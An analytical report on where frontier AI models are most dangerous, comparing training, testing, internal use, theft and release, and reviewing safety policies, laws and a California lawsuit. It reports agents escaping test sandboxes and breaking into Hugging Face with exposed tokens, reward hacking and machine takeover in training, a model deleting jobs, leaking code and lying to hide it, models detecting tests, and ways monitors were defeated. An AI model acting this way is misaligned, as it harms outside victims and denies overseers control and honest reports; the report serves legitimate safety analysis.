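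The most important difference between a model and a virus is that a model acts towards a goal. A virus escapes when a glove tears or a worker makes a mistake, and it doesn't search for gaps in containment. A biologist can therefore make a laboratory much safer by adding barriers that fail independently. If two such barriers each fail in one experiment out of 100, both fail together in one out of 10,000, and the chance of an escape over 200 experiments is about 2%.

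An agent that wants something outside can keep trying the first barrier until it gets through, then start on the second. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, a total of 200 attempts gives it about an 87% chance of passing the first barrier and a 60% chance of passing both. These figures hold only if the attempts are independent, so they are too pessimistic for a barrier with no flaw to find. Still, they show why a precaution that is good enough against accidents may be inadequate against an agent that keeps looking for a way through, as OpenAI found when agents got around its July repair of the package service.

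A model's goals can occasionally make it safer than a virus. Some agents refused to join the Hugging Face attack, and the early version of Opus 4.6 tried eight times to end its task. But a model may also behave well because it has recognised that it is being tested, which biologists don't have to consider with a virus. GPT-6 Astra stated in most of AISI's simulated runs that the results of its actions were fabricated, so an evaluator who lowers containment after a series of quiet tests may be relying on behaviour that the model shows only when it recognises a test.

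Biologists also share a scale for containment. When a scientist says "BSL-3", colleagues in other countries know roughly what kind of doors, airflow and cabinets to expect. Anthropic loosely modelled the levels in its first safety framework on this system, but AI developers have no shared scale for test environments. OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI each decided for themselves what isolation a hacking test required.

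Only some of the biological rules are binding. CDC describes the US manual as advisory and "not intended to be a regulatory document". But according to the manual, institutions funded by the National Institutes of Health must follow the agency's guidelines on recombinant DNA, which require a local biosafety committee to review most such experiments. Federal inspectors also visit laboratories that hold certain listed agents, including anthrax. The CDC laboratory was subject to these inspections in 2014, but they didn't prevent the exposure.

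AI testing has no inspectorate like the one for biology laboratories, and a close copy of it would miss models that nobody has tested yet. Biology inspectors work from a list of known agents, which doesn't include a pathogen that nobody has characterised. The new coronavirus was not on the US list in February 2020, when laboratories had to rely on interim guidance and their own risk assessments to decide how to handle it.

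## Training, internal use, theft and release compared

A model can cause harm before and after testing, just as a pathogen can escape from a laboratory when no one is studying it. Testing combines unknown abilities, missing safeguards and weak containment, and training comes close to the same combination.

### What agents learned in training

The behaviour behind the July attack goes back at least to 8 May 2026, according to OpenAI's technical report. OpenAI had unintentionally given an agent in a training run an impossible task, which was to fill in a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive without internet access. The agent kept looking for a solution and tried to trick the shared package service into fetching material from the internet. This failed, but the agent accidentally left a file on the service. Four days later, another agent that was missing a file deliberately left a note there,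 and the first message board grew from such notes.

Agents also acted against an outside company before July. On 13 May, an agent in training looked for the same missing file on Hugging Face, using a login token that one of the site's users had publicly exposed. On 26 May, agents in another research workload found six exposed tokens, used them to create a repository on Hugging Face, and set up a program there that relayed web traffic. OpenAI has no evidence that this activity was connected to the July attack.

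Several of the argument's premises therefore hold for training too. Developers know even less about a model's abilities during training than when formal testing begins, production safeguards are often missing, and OpenAI's training and test runs relied on the same package service. The main difference is that nobody had told the agents in early May to attack anything.

Training can also reinforce successful cheating by rewarding it, a hazard that most tests lack. One agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a flaw in the set-up, copied the hidden original and received a reward. Another had to give a social media post a particular time, but its interface had no way to set one. The agent discovered that its browser had administrator privileges and used them to take control of the machine and change the time, which OpenAI's training also rewarded.

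Suppose a model tries such a trick in one of every 10,000 attempts, and each round of training doubles the rate. After ten rounds, it would try the trick about one time in ten. A test usually leaves the weights unchanged, so a bad act in one run doesn't make the next run worse unless the agents can communicate.

When OpenAI reviewed its training records after the attack, it found that cheating and probing had increased during training that contributed to the research model. The overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents had stayed fairly constant, but serious cases, such as sharing data, had risen sharply. The agents that rebuilt the message board in July ran on a model that had been trained while the earlier board existed. On 8 August, before OpenAI published this evidence, Willison suspected that training was the key to what went wrong.

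The July attack happened during testing, but much of its harm belongs to training if we assign harm to the stage where the habit behind it began.

Developers can undo what a model has learned if they notice in time. In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of Mythos Preview's training. The model had begun to write notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It was also gaming a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. Anthropic changed the tasks and restarted from a checkpoint saved before these habits appeared.

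Anthropic was producing training tasks faster than it could check them, so in April it froze all changes for about a month. It flagged over 10% of the environments (the tasks and their scoring) for problems such as broken tasks and rewards that a model could obtain by cheating. Human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings from the automatic monitors as false alarms.

Some mistakes in training could make later stages more dangerous. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) reports that an error let the programs that assign rewards read Mythos Preview's chain of thought in about 8% of its reinforcement learning episodes. Training with this error could teach a model to keep incriminating reasoning out of its chain of thought, which would weaken monitoring in tests, in internal use and after release. Anthropic doesn't know whether the error had a significant effect.

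After July, both companies treated training, as well as testing, as a source of danger. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on new models for two weeks, according to The Stack's *OpenAI took a two-week break from training new models to improve safety*. Anthropic paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

Even so, training has caused little known harm outside the companies. Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts, many of them from training, and found no further incident as serious as those in its hacking tests. Training appears much safer per run than a hacking test, probably because few training tasks call for an attack. But mistakes made in training carry over into every later stage.

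### METR's case against waiting for release

In January 2025, METR argued that developers and evaluators, itself included, had focused too much on testing models just before release. Such testing is standard for ordinary products. Carmakers run crash tests, toymakers check for choking hazards and drug companies run clinical trials. This works when the main risk is to the customer, and METR accepted that it would suit AI if most of the harm came from malicious users or mass adoption. But even before a company releases a powerful model, the model can endanger people who have never used it.

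METR's first concern was theft, which safety tests do little to prevent. Someone could steal the weights and use the model to do harm, or steal the methods used to develop it and build another.

Employees could also misuse the model, for ideological or practical reasons. METR thought society would probably not want a few people to decide in secret how to use an extremely powerful system. If a company tests a model only after its staff have started using it, the test comes too late to prevent such misuse.

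Finally, the model might pursue goals that nobody intended. An agent with access to the company's systems could sabotage research, copy its own weights to outside computers, or persuade or coerce people into supporting it. METR noted that some of this could happen even during training.

In METR's view, secrecy makes these risks worse because a company that announces its models only on release exposes people to a danger they don't know about and haven't consented to. METR wanted developers to forecast models' abilities before training and to test for dangerous ones before widespread internal use at the latest. It also wanted them to secure the weights before building anything more powerful, monitor internal use, and disclose how they make these decisions.

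METR still considered tests before release necessary because they can prevent harms such as cybercrime by customers. It objected that these tests come late and cover too little, and it called for more testing, done earlier. Its argument therefore does not directly support the claim that testing is the riskiest stage.

Apollo Research made a similar case three months later. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) called internal deployment a key source of both the benefits and the risks of frontier AI, because the most advanced systems will run first inside the companies that build them. Hobbhahn co-wrote the paper, so his view that release is no longer the important barrier predates the Hugging Face attack.

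### Mythos Preview inside Anthropic

The best-documented case of internal use is Mythos Preview, which Anthropic's staff used before any outside customer. They used it for coding, research, model training and security, often with little human involvement. Although it had no permission to manage access controls, it had the opportunity to do most of the things Anthropic worried about, such as undermining safety research, hiding weaknesses in code, corrupting the training data of later models, or running an unmonitored copy of itself on company computers.

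Anthropic introduced a 24-hour review of the model's alignment before letting it work more widely as an agent inside the company. *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* (Verma and Tkeshelashvili, 2026) reports that the most concerning behaviour emerged only after this review, during monitored internal use. Anthropic had been most worried about long tasks on networked systems, which are hard to examine in a day. It later wrote that it had not known the level of risk when it first chose to deploy the model internally.

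Most of the damage was to Anthropic. In one case, a user asked an early version of the model to end a single evaluation job, and it shut down other jobs as well. In another, the model posted internal code on a public page, against the user's wishes. Anthropic's monitors detected the model lying about such actions, or trying to make them harder to notice, in fewer than one in 500,000 completions (0.0002%). A completion is a single response, and a long run contains many. If a run had 500 completions, this would happen in at most about one run in 1,000.

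Anthropic then added training that penalised such behaviour, and all the severe cases it saw involved versions that predated some of its most effective changes. Internal use had worked as a test and had found problems that the official tests missed, partly because a model can't dismiss real work as a test as easily as it can an artificial scenario. But finding problems this way put the company's own infrastructure at risk.

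Anthropic concluded that the risk of serious harm from Mythos Preview's own misbehaviour was "very low, but higher than for previous models". It also called the model its best-aligned so far. Risk can rise even as alignment improves, because a more capable model gets harder work and less supervision, and can do more damage when it fails.

The conclusion depends heavily on catching misbehaviour after the fact. Automatic monitors read most of the company's agent use, and researchers review around 50 suspicious runs a week. Anthropic argues that a model which attacked once would probably attack again and so give the monitors another chance. Suppose the model has n equally good opportunities and takes each with probability p. The chance of exactly one attack is then

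n × p × (1 − p)^(n − 1)

The chance of exactly one attack is highest when p is 1/n, where it is about 37% for large n. Anthropic points out that the model is therefore more likely to attack either never or at least twice. However, when p is 1/n, the chance of no attack is also about 37%, which leaves only about 26% for two or more. If the model attacked at all, it would do so exactly once 58% of the time, so the monitors would usually not get a second chance. The argument works better for a model that attacks more often, but it doesn't help with irreversible attacks, such as copying the weights to an outside server.

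The monitors also had known gaps. A METR researcher spent three weeks trying to defeat them, and the best strategy worked almost every time. Anthropic thinks the model would be unlikely to find such a strategy without inside knowledge, but admits that this protection relies significantly on obscurity. In two real incidents, Mythos Preview accidentally deleted large numbers of computing jobs. The first monitor flagged both incidents, but a later filter kept the flags from reaching the researchers.

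Even this monitoring was better than what many tests had. Anthropic wrote in August that its security work had overlooked evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". OpenAI monitored most of its internal coding agents but not the tests that led to the July attack. Both companies monitored their models more closely in internal use than in some of their most dangerous tests, which supports the claim that testing is riskier per run. Internal use may still have the worst possible outcome, because a model used inside the company can affect its research, security and future models.

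### METR's 44 incidents

For its first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to learn whether agents inside these companies could start a rogue deployment. A rogue deployment is a set of agents that run without human knowledge or permission.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that the agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal rogue deployment. However, they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it going against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

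The motive METR had in mind was completing a task. Agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish, or to appear to have finished. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain lasting power. The July attack fits METR's description.

METR also collected cases in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44.

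| Where METR found the incident | Incidents |
|---|---|
| METR's own capability tests | 18 |
| Anthropic's system cards | 21 |
| An OpenAI blog post | 3 |
| Companies that reported anonymously | 2 |

In 25 of the incidents, the agent exceeded its permissions and deceived someone. In five, it took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer inspection. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught every case.

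METR believes most of the 24 incidents from public documents happened during real use. On a simple count, then, real use produced about as many of these incidents as testing, or slightly more. But METR found more than 100 cheating solutions in its own tests and listed only the 18 most interesting incidents. If it had counted 100 of those solutions as incidents, testing's share would have been 79% instead of 41%.

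The number of incidents counted from real use depends on what companies choose to publish. Thirteen of the 44 come from the system card for Mythos Preview, possibly only because Anthropic looked harder or disclosed more than its competitors. METR says it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or didn't disclose. The list is good evidence that agents misbehave during ordinary work as well as in tests, but not of where they do so more often.

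### Stolen weights and borrowed access

A thief can take a model's weights at any time from the first saved checkpoint until the developer deletes the last copy. For this reason, METR considers training less reversible than internal use or release. A company can end the risks of internal use by stopping it, but a company that stops training still has weights worth stealing.

In April 2026, Anthropic's protections for its weights covered theft by most criminals, activists and corporate spies, but not by nation states with novel methods of attack or sophisticated insiders with access to the systems that process the weights. A second employee has to approve access to the weights, and the network limits how fast data can leave. Because the files are so large, this limit gives security staff time to notice a theft. At 10 megabytes a second, for example, a thief would need more than two days to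 copy two terabytes.

Testing adds little to this danger if outside testers use the model remotely and never hold the weights. The exception is a test that produces a more dangerous version of the model, as OpenAI's gpt-oss study did. A model under test could also attack the systems around it. The July agents gained administrator control of an OpenAI research cluster, though there is no indication that they were trying to take the weights.

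Someone who stole a model's weights could remove its safeguards and run it indefinitely. This could do far more harm than a typical test incident, but outsiders have almost no evidence for estimating how likely such a theft is.

Unauthorised access to a model that stays on the company's servers is less serious, and it has already happened. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that it would give Mythos Preview to selected organisations for defensive security work. A handful of people in a private online forum gained access to the model the same day, according to Reuters' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). Bloomberg reported the breach two weeks later.

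One member of the group was a contractor for Anthropic or worked for one; Fortune (2026) describes the member as a third-party contractor. The group guessed where to find the model from information about Anthropic's past practices, which hackers had earlier stolen from Mercor, a start-up that helps to train AI models. The group had used Mythos Preview continuously since 7 April and still had access when Bloomberg's report appeared, but had reportedly not used it for cyberattacks. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a vendor's systems. According to Tech Brew (2026), it had found no evidence that the breach affected its own systems.

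Anthropic had limited the release to reduce misuse, but more than 40 organisations received access, and an outsider could potentially get in through any of them. If each of 40 organisations independently had a 1% chance of letting an outsider in during a given month, the chance of at least one doing so that month would be 33% (1 − 0.99^40). Outside testers also add to the number of organisations with access, though a developer usually has only a few.

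The breach is more an early-access problem than a testing problem. The group could use the model but didn't have its weights, so Anthropic could in principle cut the group off. Unless weights leak, even a serious breach of this kind ends when the company finds and closes the account.

### Misuse after release

Release gives everyone access to a model, including people who want to cause harm. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its coding tool, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them. The victims included healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies, and some ransom demands exceeded $500,000.

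In November 2025, Anthropic described a larger operation, in which a group it linked to the Chinese state used Claude Code against about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. The group broke into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the work. The attackers told Claude that it worked for a security firm and was running defensive tests.

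The attackers in these campaigns got past the safeguards of public products, using models much weaker than those of 2026. The extortion campaign alone had more known victims than all the disclosed test incidents in which a model broke into somebody's systems. But criminals and spies attacked organisations long before they had language models, and might have attacked some of these victims without them. The attack on Hugging Face, by contrast, would not have happened without the test, because nobody at OpenAI wanted to break in.

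Release probably also produces more expected incidents than testing once a model has millions of users. If the model stays on the developer's servers, the developer can respond by banning accounts, strengthening safeguards or withdrawing the product. Even in the July attack, OpenAI could identify the model responsible and control access to it (Fortune, 2026). A model that nobody could locate or shut off would be a much harder problem.

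Once a developer releases a model's weights openly, it can't recall the copies that others have downloaded. If someone later discovers a dangerous ability in the model, everyone who downloaded it earlier already has a copy with that ability.

Delaying release doesn't remove the risk, because the company may keep using the model internally. *Beware delaying public deployment*, a tentative essay, warns that well-meant delays may cause harm by widening the gap between the models that companies use and those the public can see. If staff use a model more heavily during the delay, some of the risk moves from release to internal use. The delay could still reduce the total risk if the company monitors internal use well enough or uses the time to improve the safeguards.

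### Whether release is still the barrier

Good evidence supports Hobbhahn's claim that external deployment is no longer the important barrier for harm that a model causes on its own. OpenAI's research model attacked Hugging Face without ever being deployed outside the company, and agents in training had used strangers' credentials two months earlier. A rule that applied only at release would have prevented neither incident. Axios reports that some evaluators have concluded that outsiders should test models during training instead of just before release.

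The claim is much weaker for deliberate misuse. The extortionist and the spies needed a model they could use, and they got one through release. Thieves and contractors can get access to a model before release, but many people with fewer resources can't.

Hobbhahn's view also covers training, so it doesn't single out testing either. Hacking tests stand out from training and internal use because the model is instructed to attack and because developers monitored some of the tests poorly before August 2026. Testing involves fewer runs than theft or release and, unlike them, leaves the developer in control of the weights.

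The table below lists only harms that companies, victims or journalists have disclosed, so a stage that nobody investigates will look safer than it is.

| | Training | Testing | Internal use | Theft or unauthorised access | Release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Weeks to months | Days to months | Starts before release and may continue after it | Possible whenever a copy exists | Months to years |
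| Number of runs | Millions | Dozens to over 100,000 | Unpublished, but use is heavy | As many as the thief can pay for | Millions or more for a popular model |
| Safeguards | Sandbox; monitoring of many runs | Sandbox; classifiers off in hacking tests; patchy monitoring | Monitoring of most agent use, largely after the fact | None that a thief with the weights can't remove | Fullest on hosted products; removable on open weights |
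| Permissions | Tools in a sandbox, sometimes limited internet access | Tools in a sandbox; instructions to attack in hacking tests | Real code, data and computing clusters | Whatever the thief allows | Whatever the user allows |
| Reversibility | Developer can return to an earlier checkpoint | Staff can stop the runs but can't undo a break-in | Company can stop use, but hidden changes may remain | Company can close an account but can't recall weights | Company can withdraw a hosted model but can't recall open weights |
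| Documented harm | Use of strangers' credentials; bad habits that carried over into tests | Break-ins at Hugging Face and several other organisations | Deleted computing jobs; internal code made public | At least two weeks' use of Mythos Preview, with no reported cyberattacks | Data theft from at least 17 organisations; espionage against about 30 targets |

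## What company policies and laws require of the testing stage

Company policies and AI laws mostly require developers to test their models for risks. Very little in them requires developers to protect outsiders from risks that the tests themselves create, although a few provisions on internal use and development could cover those risks.

### What the companies promise

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what protections each level requires. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 companies' frameworks with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best framework on each criterion would have scored 54%. The scores cover only the companies'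 written policies at the time and don't measure what the companies did in practice.

Stelling and colleagues use "containment measures" to mean security against someone stealing a model's weights or the model copying them out itself. A developer could meet a strict standard for this and still run tests that let a model attack a third party's server, as Anthropic's models did through a misconfigured connection.

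Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has no rule on isolating tests. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July, three weeks before the company disclosed its incidents, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December. The policy centres on Risk Reports, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months to explain how dangerous its models are and whether the benefits justify the risk. Anthropic must publish an extra analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. For a model that only its staff use, it must publish this analysis within 30 days of determining that the model could pose significantly greater risks than earlier ones.

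The 30 days therefore start only after Anthropic learns something alarming about the model, often from a test. At OpenAI, five days passed between the first post on the agents' new message board and the end of the Hugging Face attack. Under a deadline like Anthropic's, an analysis would have come weeks too late.

The policy also covers only catastrophic risks, such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems", and none of the break-ins disclosed in 2026 was nearly that severe.

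An earlier version of the policy, in force from October 2024, went further. For models that needed Anthropic's third level of protection, it called for "a combination of access controls and monitoring" during internal use and safety testing. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and the current rules have no equivalent. But the old requirement was mostly about misuse by people. Anthropic wrote in plans published in October 2024 that vetting outside partners would compensate for relaxing safeguards in a safety test. Vetting helps against dishonest testers, but the models attacked real targets even though AISI and Irregular had no wish to attack anyone.

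Test isolation has since become an indirect part of Anthropic's commitments. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) has sections on sandboxing and monitoring in training and evaluations. The scaling policy requires Anthropic either to keep its practices in line with what a Risk Report describes or to track and report noteworthy changes, so it can still weaken a sandbox if it reports the change.

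The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires tests of every frontier model the company plans to deploy externally, and of agents that only its staff use if they are a substantial advance. A model rated "High" needs safeguards before deployment, and one rated "Critical" needs them during development too. This last requirement implies that an unreleased model can be dangerous. But the rating depends on test results, so OpenAI can't use it to decide how strong the sandbox should be for the test that produces it. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that OpenAI has since July created a separate framework for identifying agents that act against the company's instructions or goals.

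Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) relies on early-warning tests, which are meant to show that a model is approaching a dangerous level before it gets there. The framework also describes protections for "high-stakes internal deployments" in which a model might undermine human control, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026). Early warning is the most promising of these approaches for choosing a sandbox, because the developer can strengthen its precautions before it needs them. But it works only if models improve in small enough steps, and OpenAI's models went from never succeeding on AISI's hardest practice network to succeeding in every completed run within a few months.

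### What the laws add

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the developer assesses and limits catastrophic risk from "the internal use of its frontier models", including the risk that a model gets around oversight. Developers must review their protections before they deploy a model or "use it extensively internally". They must also report on the risks of internal use "every three months or pursuant to another reasonable schedule".

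It is debatable whether a safety test counts as internal use. Delaney and colleagues would count the use of unreleased models, and of released models that run inside the company with "reduced safety filters". That would cover OpenAI's and Anthropic's own tests, but perhaps not AISI's, which took place outside the companies.

Even if SB 53 covers tests, it sets no minimum standard for protections. A developer can face a fine of up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, but a badly isolated test isn't a violation if the framework doesn't promise to isolate tests. The developer also writes the text that regulators have to interpret. In February 2026, a watchdog group alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI disputed this and said the relevant wording in its framework was ambiguous (Fortune, 2026).

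New York's RAISE Act has substantially the same text on frameworks and internal use, but takes effect only on 1 January 2027.

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to treating testing as a source of risk, because it requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce risks from development as well as use. Companies can show that they comply by signing a Code of Practice. The Code's safety and security chapter defines use as "use of the model by the Signatory or other actors", which seems to include a developer's own tests. Signatories must also protect against "(self-)exfiltration or sabotage carried out by models". But Delaney and colleagues point out that the Act does not specify whether it covers internal use. A developer could argue that a research model it never intends to sell falls outside the Act.

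The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which AI companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, is voluntary. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026) reports that six companies have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later. Auditors could examine how a company isolates its tests, but whether they have to will depend on those standards.

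| Document | When the developer must assess a model | Unreleased models | Protection while a test runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy, version 3.4 | Every 3–6 months, and for some new models | The riskiest, within 30 days of that finding | No rule, but Risk Reports describe sandboxing |
| OpenAI's framework, April 2025 | Before deployment | Includes major internal agents | Safeguards during development for models already rated "Critical" |
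| Google DeepMind's framework, version 3.0 | At intervals and before launch | Includes some high-stakes internal use | Security against theft of the weights |
| EU Code of Practice | Throughout the model's life | Arguably included | Security against theft, self-exfiltration and sabotage |
| SB 53 and RAISE | On the developer's own schedule | Includes internal use | Whatever the developer has promised |
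| White House Accord | Outside audit, with auditors hired by 31 December | Depends on standards still to come | Depends on standards still to come |

Several of these rules apply to unreleased models, but they mostly concern what the models might do in the company's own work or what a thief might do with them. None sets a standard for isolating a model whose abilities nobody has measured. In biology, by contrast, lab staff choose provisional containment measures before starting work on a new pathogen.

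On 30 November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep pace with development, as Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The pause protects the public from misuse of those models, but it doesn't address the risks of testing, which Anthropic may continue in the meantime.

### When a developer must report an incident

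SB 53 requires developers to report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. But the Hugging Face attack fell outside the law, as the public broadcaster KQED reported. Loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Other harm counts if it results from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

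A model that deceives its developer to get around controls can count as a reportable incident even if no one is injured, provided the deception shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe. The law exempts deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it, which makes sense because developers would otherwise have to report every test that succeeded in eliciting deception. The exemption would not clearly have covered OpenAI's test, which was designed to measure hacking. Even without the exemption, someone would have had to show that the agents made a catastrophe materially more likely by altering their records to fool a scorer.

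The RAISE Act shortens the deadline to 72 hours but uses similar definitions. The EU Code's deadlines range from two to 15 days, depending on severity. The Code also covers serious cybersecurity breaches, for which the deadline is five days. An attack like the one on Hugging Face could qualify under the Code even if it hurt no one, provided that the EU AI Act covers the model.

A reporting deadline also helps only if the developer knows about the incident. Anthropic's earliest known break-in happened in January 2026, and the company discovered it in August. If a rule had required a report within 15 days of discovery, Anthropic could have reported the break-in seven months after it happened and still complied.

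These reports go to governments, not to the organisation whose systems the model entered. Data-breach laws generally make the organisation that held the data responsible for telling its customers. After a test incident, that is the organisation the model entered, and it can't warn anyone if it hasn't noticed the intrusion.

### People who never agreed to take part

A security firm gets the owner's permission before it attacks a company's network as an exercise. The organisations that models broke into in 2026 had not given permission. Hugging Face discovered and stopped the intrusion itself, but the first two organisations that Anthropic contacted learned from Anthropic that they had been broken into. The intrusions also harmed people with no connection to AI testing. At Hugging Face, the agents accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity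 failures* (2026).

The alleged victims also include public bodies. On 12 November, Public Citizen and three other non-profits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Their complaint, Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), lists an attempt to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library, unauthorised access to an Australian government healthcare database, a false report to the Philadelphia police, and a bypassed paywall around Georgia's vote-count data. The plaintiffs attribute these incidents to AI models acting without human intervention, but some may have happened outside tests.

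In 2023, ARC Evals could keep its agents away from people who had not consented because a person watched every run. When thousands of agents run for days, nobody can get consent in advance from the people a model might harm, because nobody knows whom it will target. Outsiders therefore have to rely on the sandbox and on the developer's willingness to pay for a good one.

A developer has less incentive to prevent harm if others bear most of it. Suppose, with invented figures, that a better sandbox costs $2 million and cuts the chance of a break-in from 10% to 2%, and that a break-in does $50 million of damage. The sandbox prevents $4 million of expected damage (8% of $50 million), so it is worth buying. But a developer that expects to pay for only a fifth of the damage would save just $0.8 million, so it won't buy the sandbox if it cares only about money. A developer that had to pay for all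 the damage would buy it, which is the basic economic case for making developers liable.

### California's suit against OpenAI

State officials began to act within weeks of the Hugging Face attack. Fifteen attorneys general, led by Iowa's Brenna Bird, told OpenAI to preserve everything related to the intrusion, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). Alabama issued a subpoena in August, which its attorney general announced in *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). California served a subpoena on 30 September, and its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued on 16 November.

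In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and rejects the image of a rogue AI. He argues that OpenAI knew its models could carry out cyberattacks and behave deceptively, yet deliberately removed the protections it gives released models and ran the unprotected models in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He says OpenAI then missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped. The argument that testing concentrates risk rests on similar premises, except that Bonta thinks OpenAI knew enough about its models to expect trouble.

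The complaint also alleges that OpenAI misled the public by promising secure sandboxes and robust monitoring. According to Xinhua's account of the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents.

Bonta is suing under California's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law, which covers interference with rights a community shares. He wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. He also wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation of the competition law. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the two named defendants would owe $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. The penalties would matter only if the court counted far more violations, such as one for every customer OpenAI misled. A court order on how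 OpenAI runs its tests would probably affect the company more.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He pointed to OpenAI's technical and independent reports and its stronger safeguards, and wrote that the company would continue to engage constructively with Bonta's office. Anthropic and AISI did make similar mistakes, but that could also make the harm easier to foresee. The reply also doesn't address the allegation that OpenAI missed its own warnings.

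There is fairly strong evidence that OpenAI could have foreseen some unauthorised access to outside systems. By the end of May, agents in training had used strangers' Hugging Face credentials, and an OpenAI team had seen cases of forbidden internet access. The alert of 27 June showed agents probing the research network during the hacking test itself. It is less clear that OpenAI could have predicted a coordinated attack by about 700 agents. Courts often ask whether the general kind of harm was foreseeable, not its exact form or scale, which would favour California.

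The suit could discourage testing if courts took the theory too far. A developer runs a dangerous-capability evaluation because it suspects the model might be dangerous, so almost any evaluation could later serve as evidence that the developer knew of the danger. A company might then reduce its legal risk by testing less. In his complaint, Bonta avoids the worst of this problem by objecting to the missing safeguards and oversight, not to the decision to measure hacking ability. A court that ruled for California could preserve this distinction by asking what precautions a careful tester would have taken.

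### Who pays when a model under test breaks in?

California can sue without showing what any particular victim lost. A victim seeking compensation would have to decide whom to sue, and that differs between incidents.

| Incident | Made the model | Ran the test | Built the test environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face break-in | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Anthropic's four incidents | Anthropic | Anthropic | Irregular |
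| AISI's July test | Anthropic and OpenAI | AISI | AISI |

OpenAI is the obvious defendant in the Hugging Face case because it had all three roles. In Anthropic's incidents, Irregular might say that Anthropic should have checked the network, and Anthropic might say that it had paid for an isolated one. In AISI's test, the developers could argue that a government body had chosen to open the internet connection, while AISI could point out that most of the other models it tested that week didn't behave this way. Contracts can settle how these parties divide the cost, but they don't bind a victim who didn't sign them.

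Criminal law is poorly suited to break-ins by AI models. The main US computer-crime statute punishes people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation, but nobody at OpenAI or Anthropic intended their models' break-ins, and a court can't convict a model.

A negligence claim is more promising. The victim would have to show that the tester owed it a duty of care, took too little care and caused the loss. Logs from AI tests should make causation easier to prove than after most hacks. The type of loss may be a bigger obstacle, since courts are often reluctant to award damages for purely financial harm between strangers, and a company that spends a week repairing its servers may have suffered only financial harm.

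Another possibility is strict liability, under which a defendant pays for the harm it causes even if it took reasonable care. US courts apply this to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting. If testing were inherently the riskiest stage of a model's life, the case for treating it like blasting would be stronger. But courts also consider whether reasonable care would remove most of the danger. The 2026 incidents depended on open connections, missing monitoring and ignored alerts, all of which reasonable care could have prevented, so negligence seems the better fit. That could change if models begin to escape well-built sandboxes.

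### Letting outsiders investigate

A developer that investigates its own incident has an interest in the result, and it may also be wrong. OpenAI's and Anthropic's first accounts each needed correction or met a serious challenge, OpenAI's over what its agents were looking for and Anthropic's over whether its models were at fault. The cause matters to other developers because a better scorer, a better sandbox and better training would each prevent different incidents.

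Outsiders have so far investigated on terms the companies agreed to. The team from METR and Redwood Research had good access to records of the July attack, but it did not examine OpenAI's response, and OpenAI could redact the team's report. California has subpoena power, but Bonta complains that OpenAI sent him little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and refused to give details of all its known incidents.

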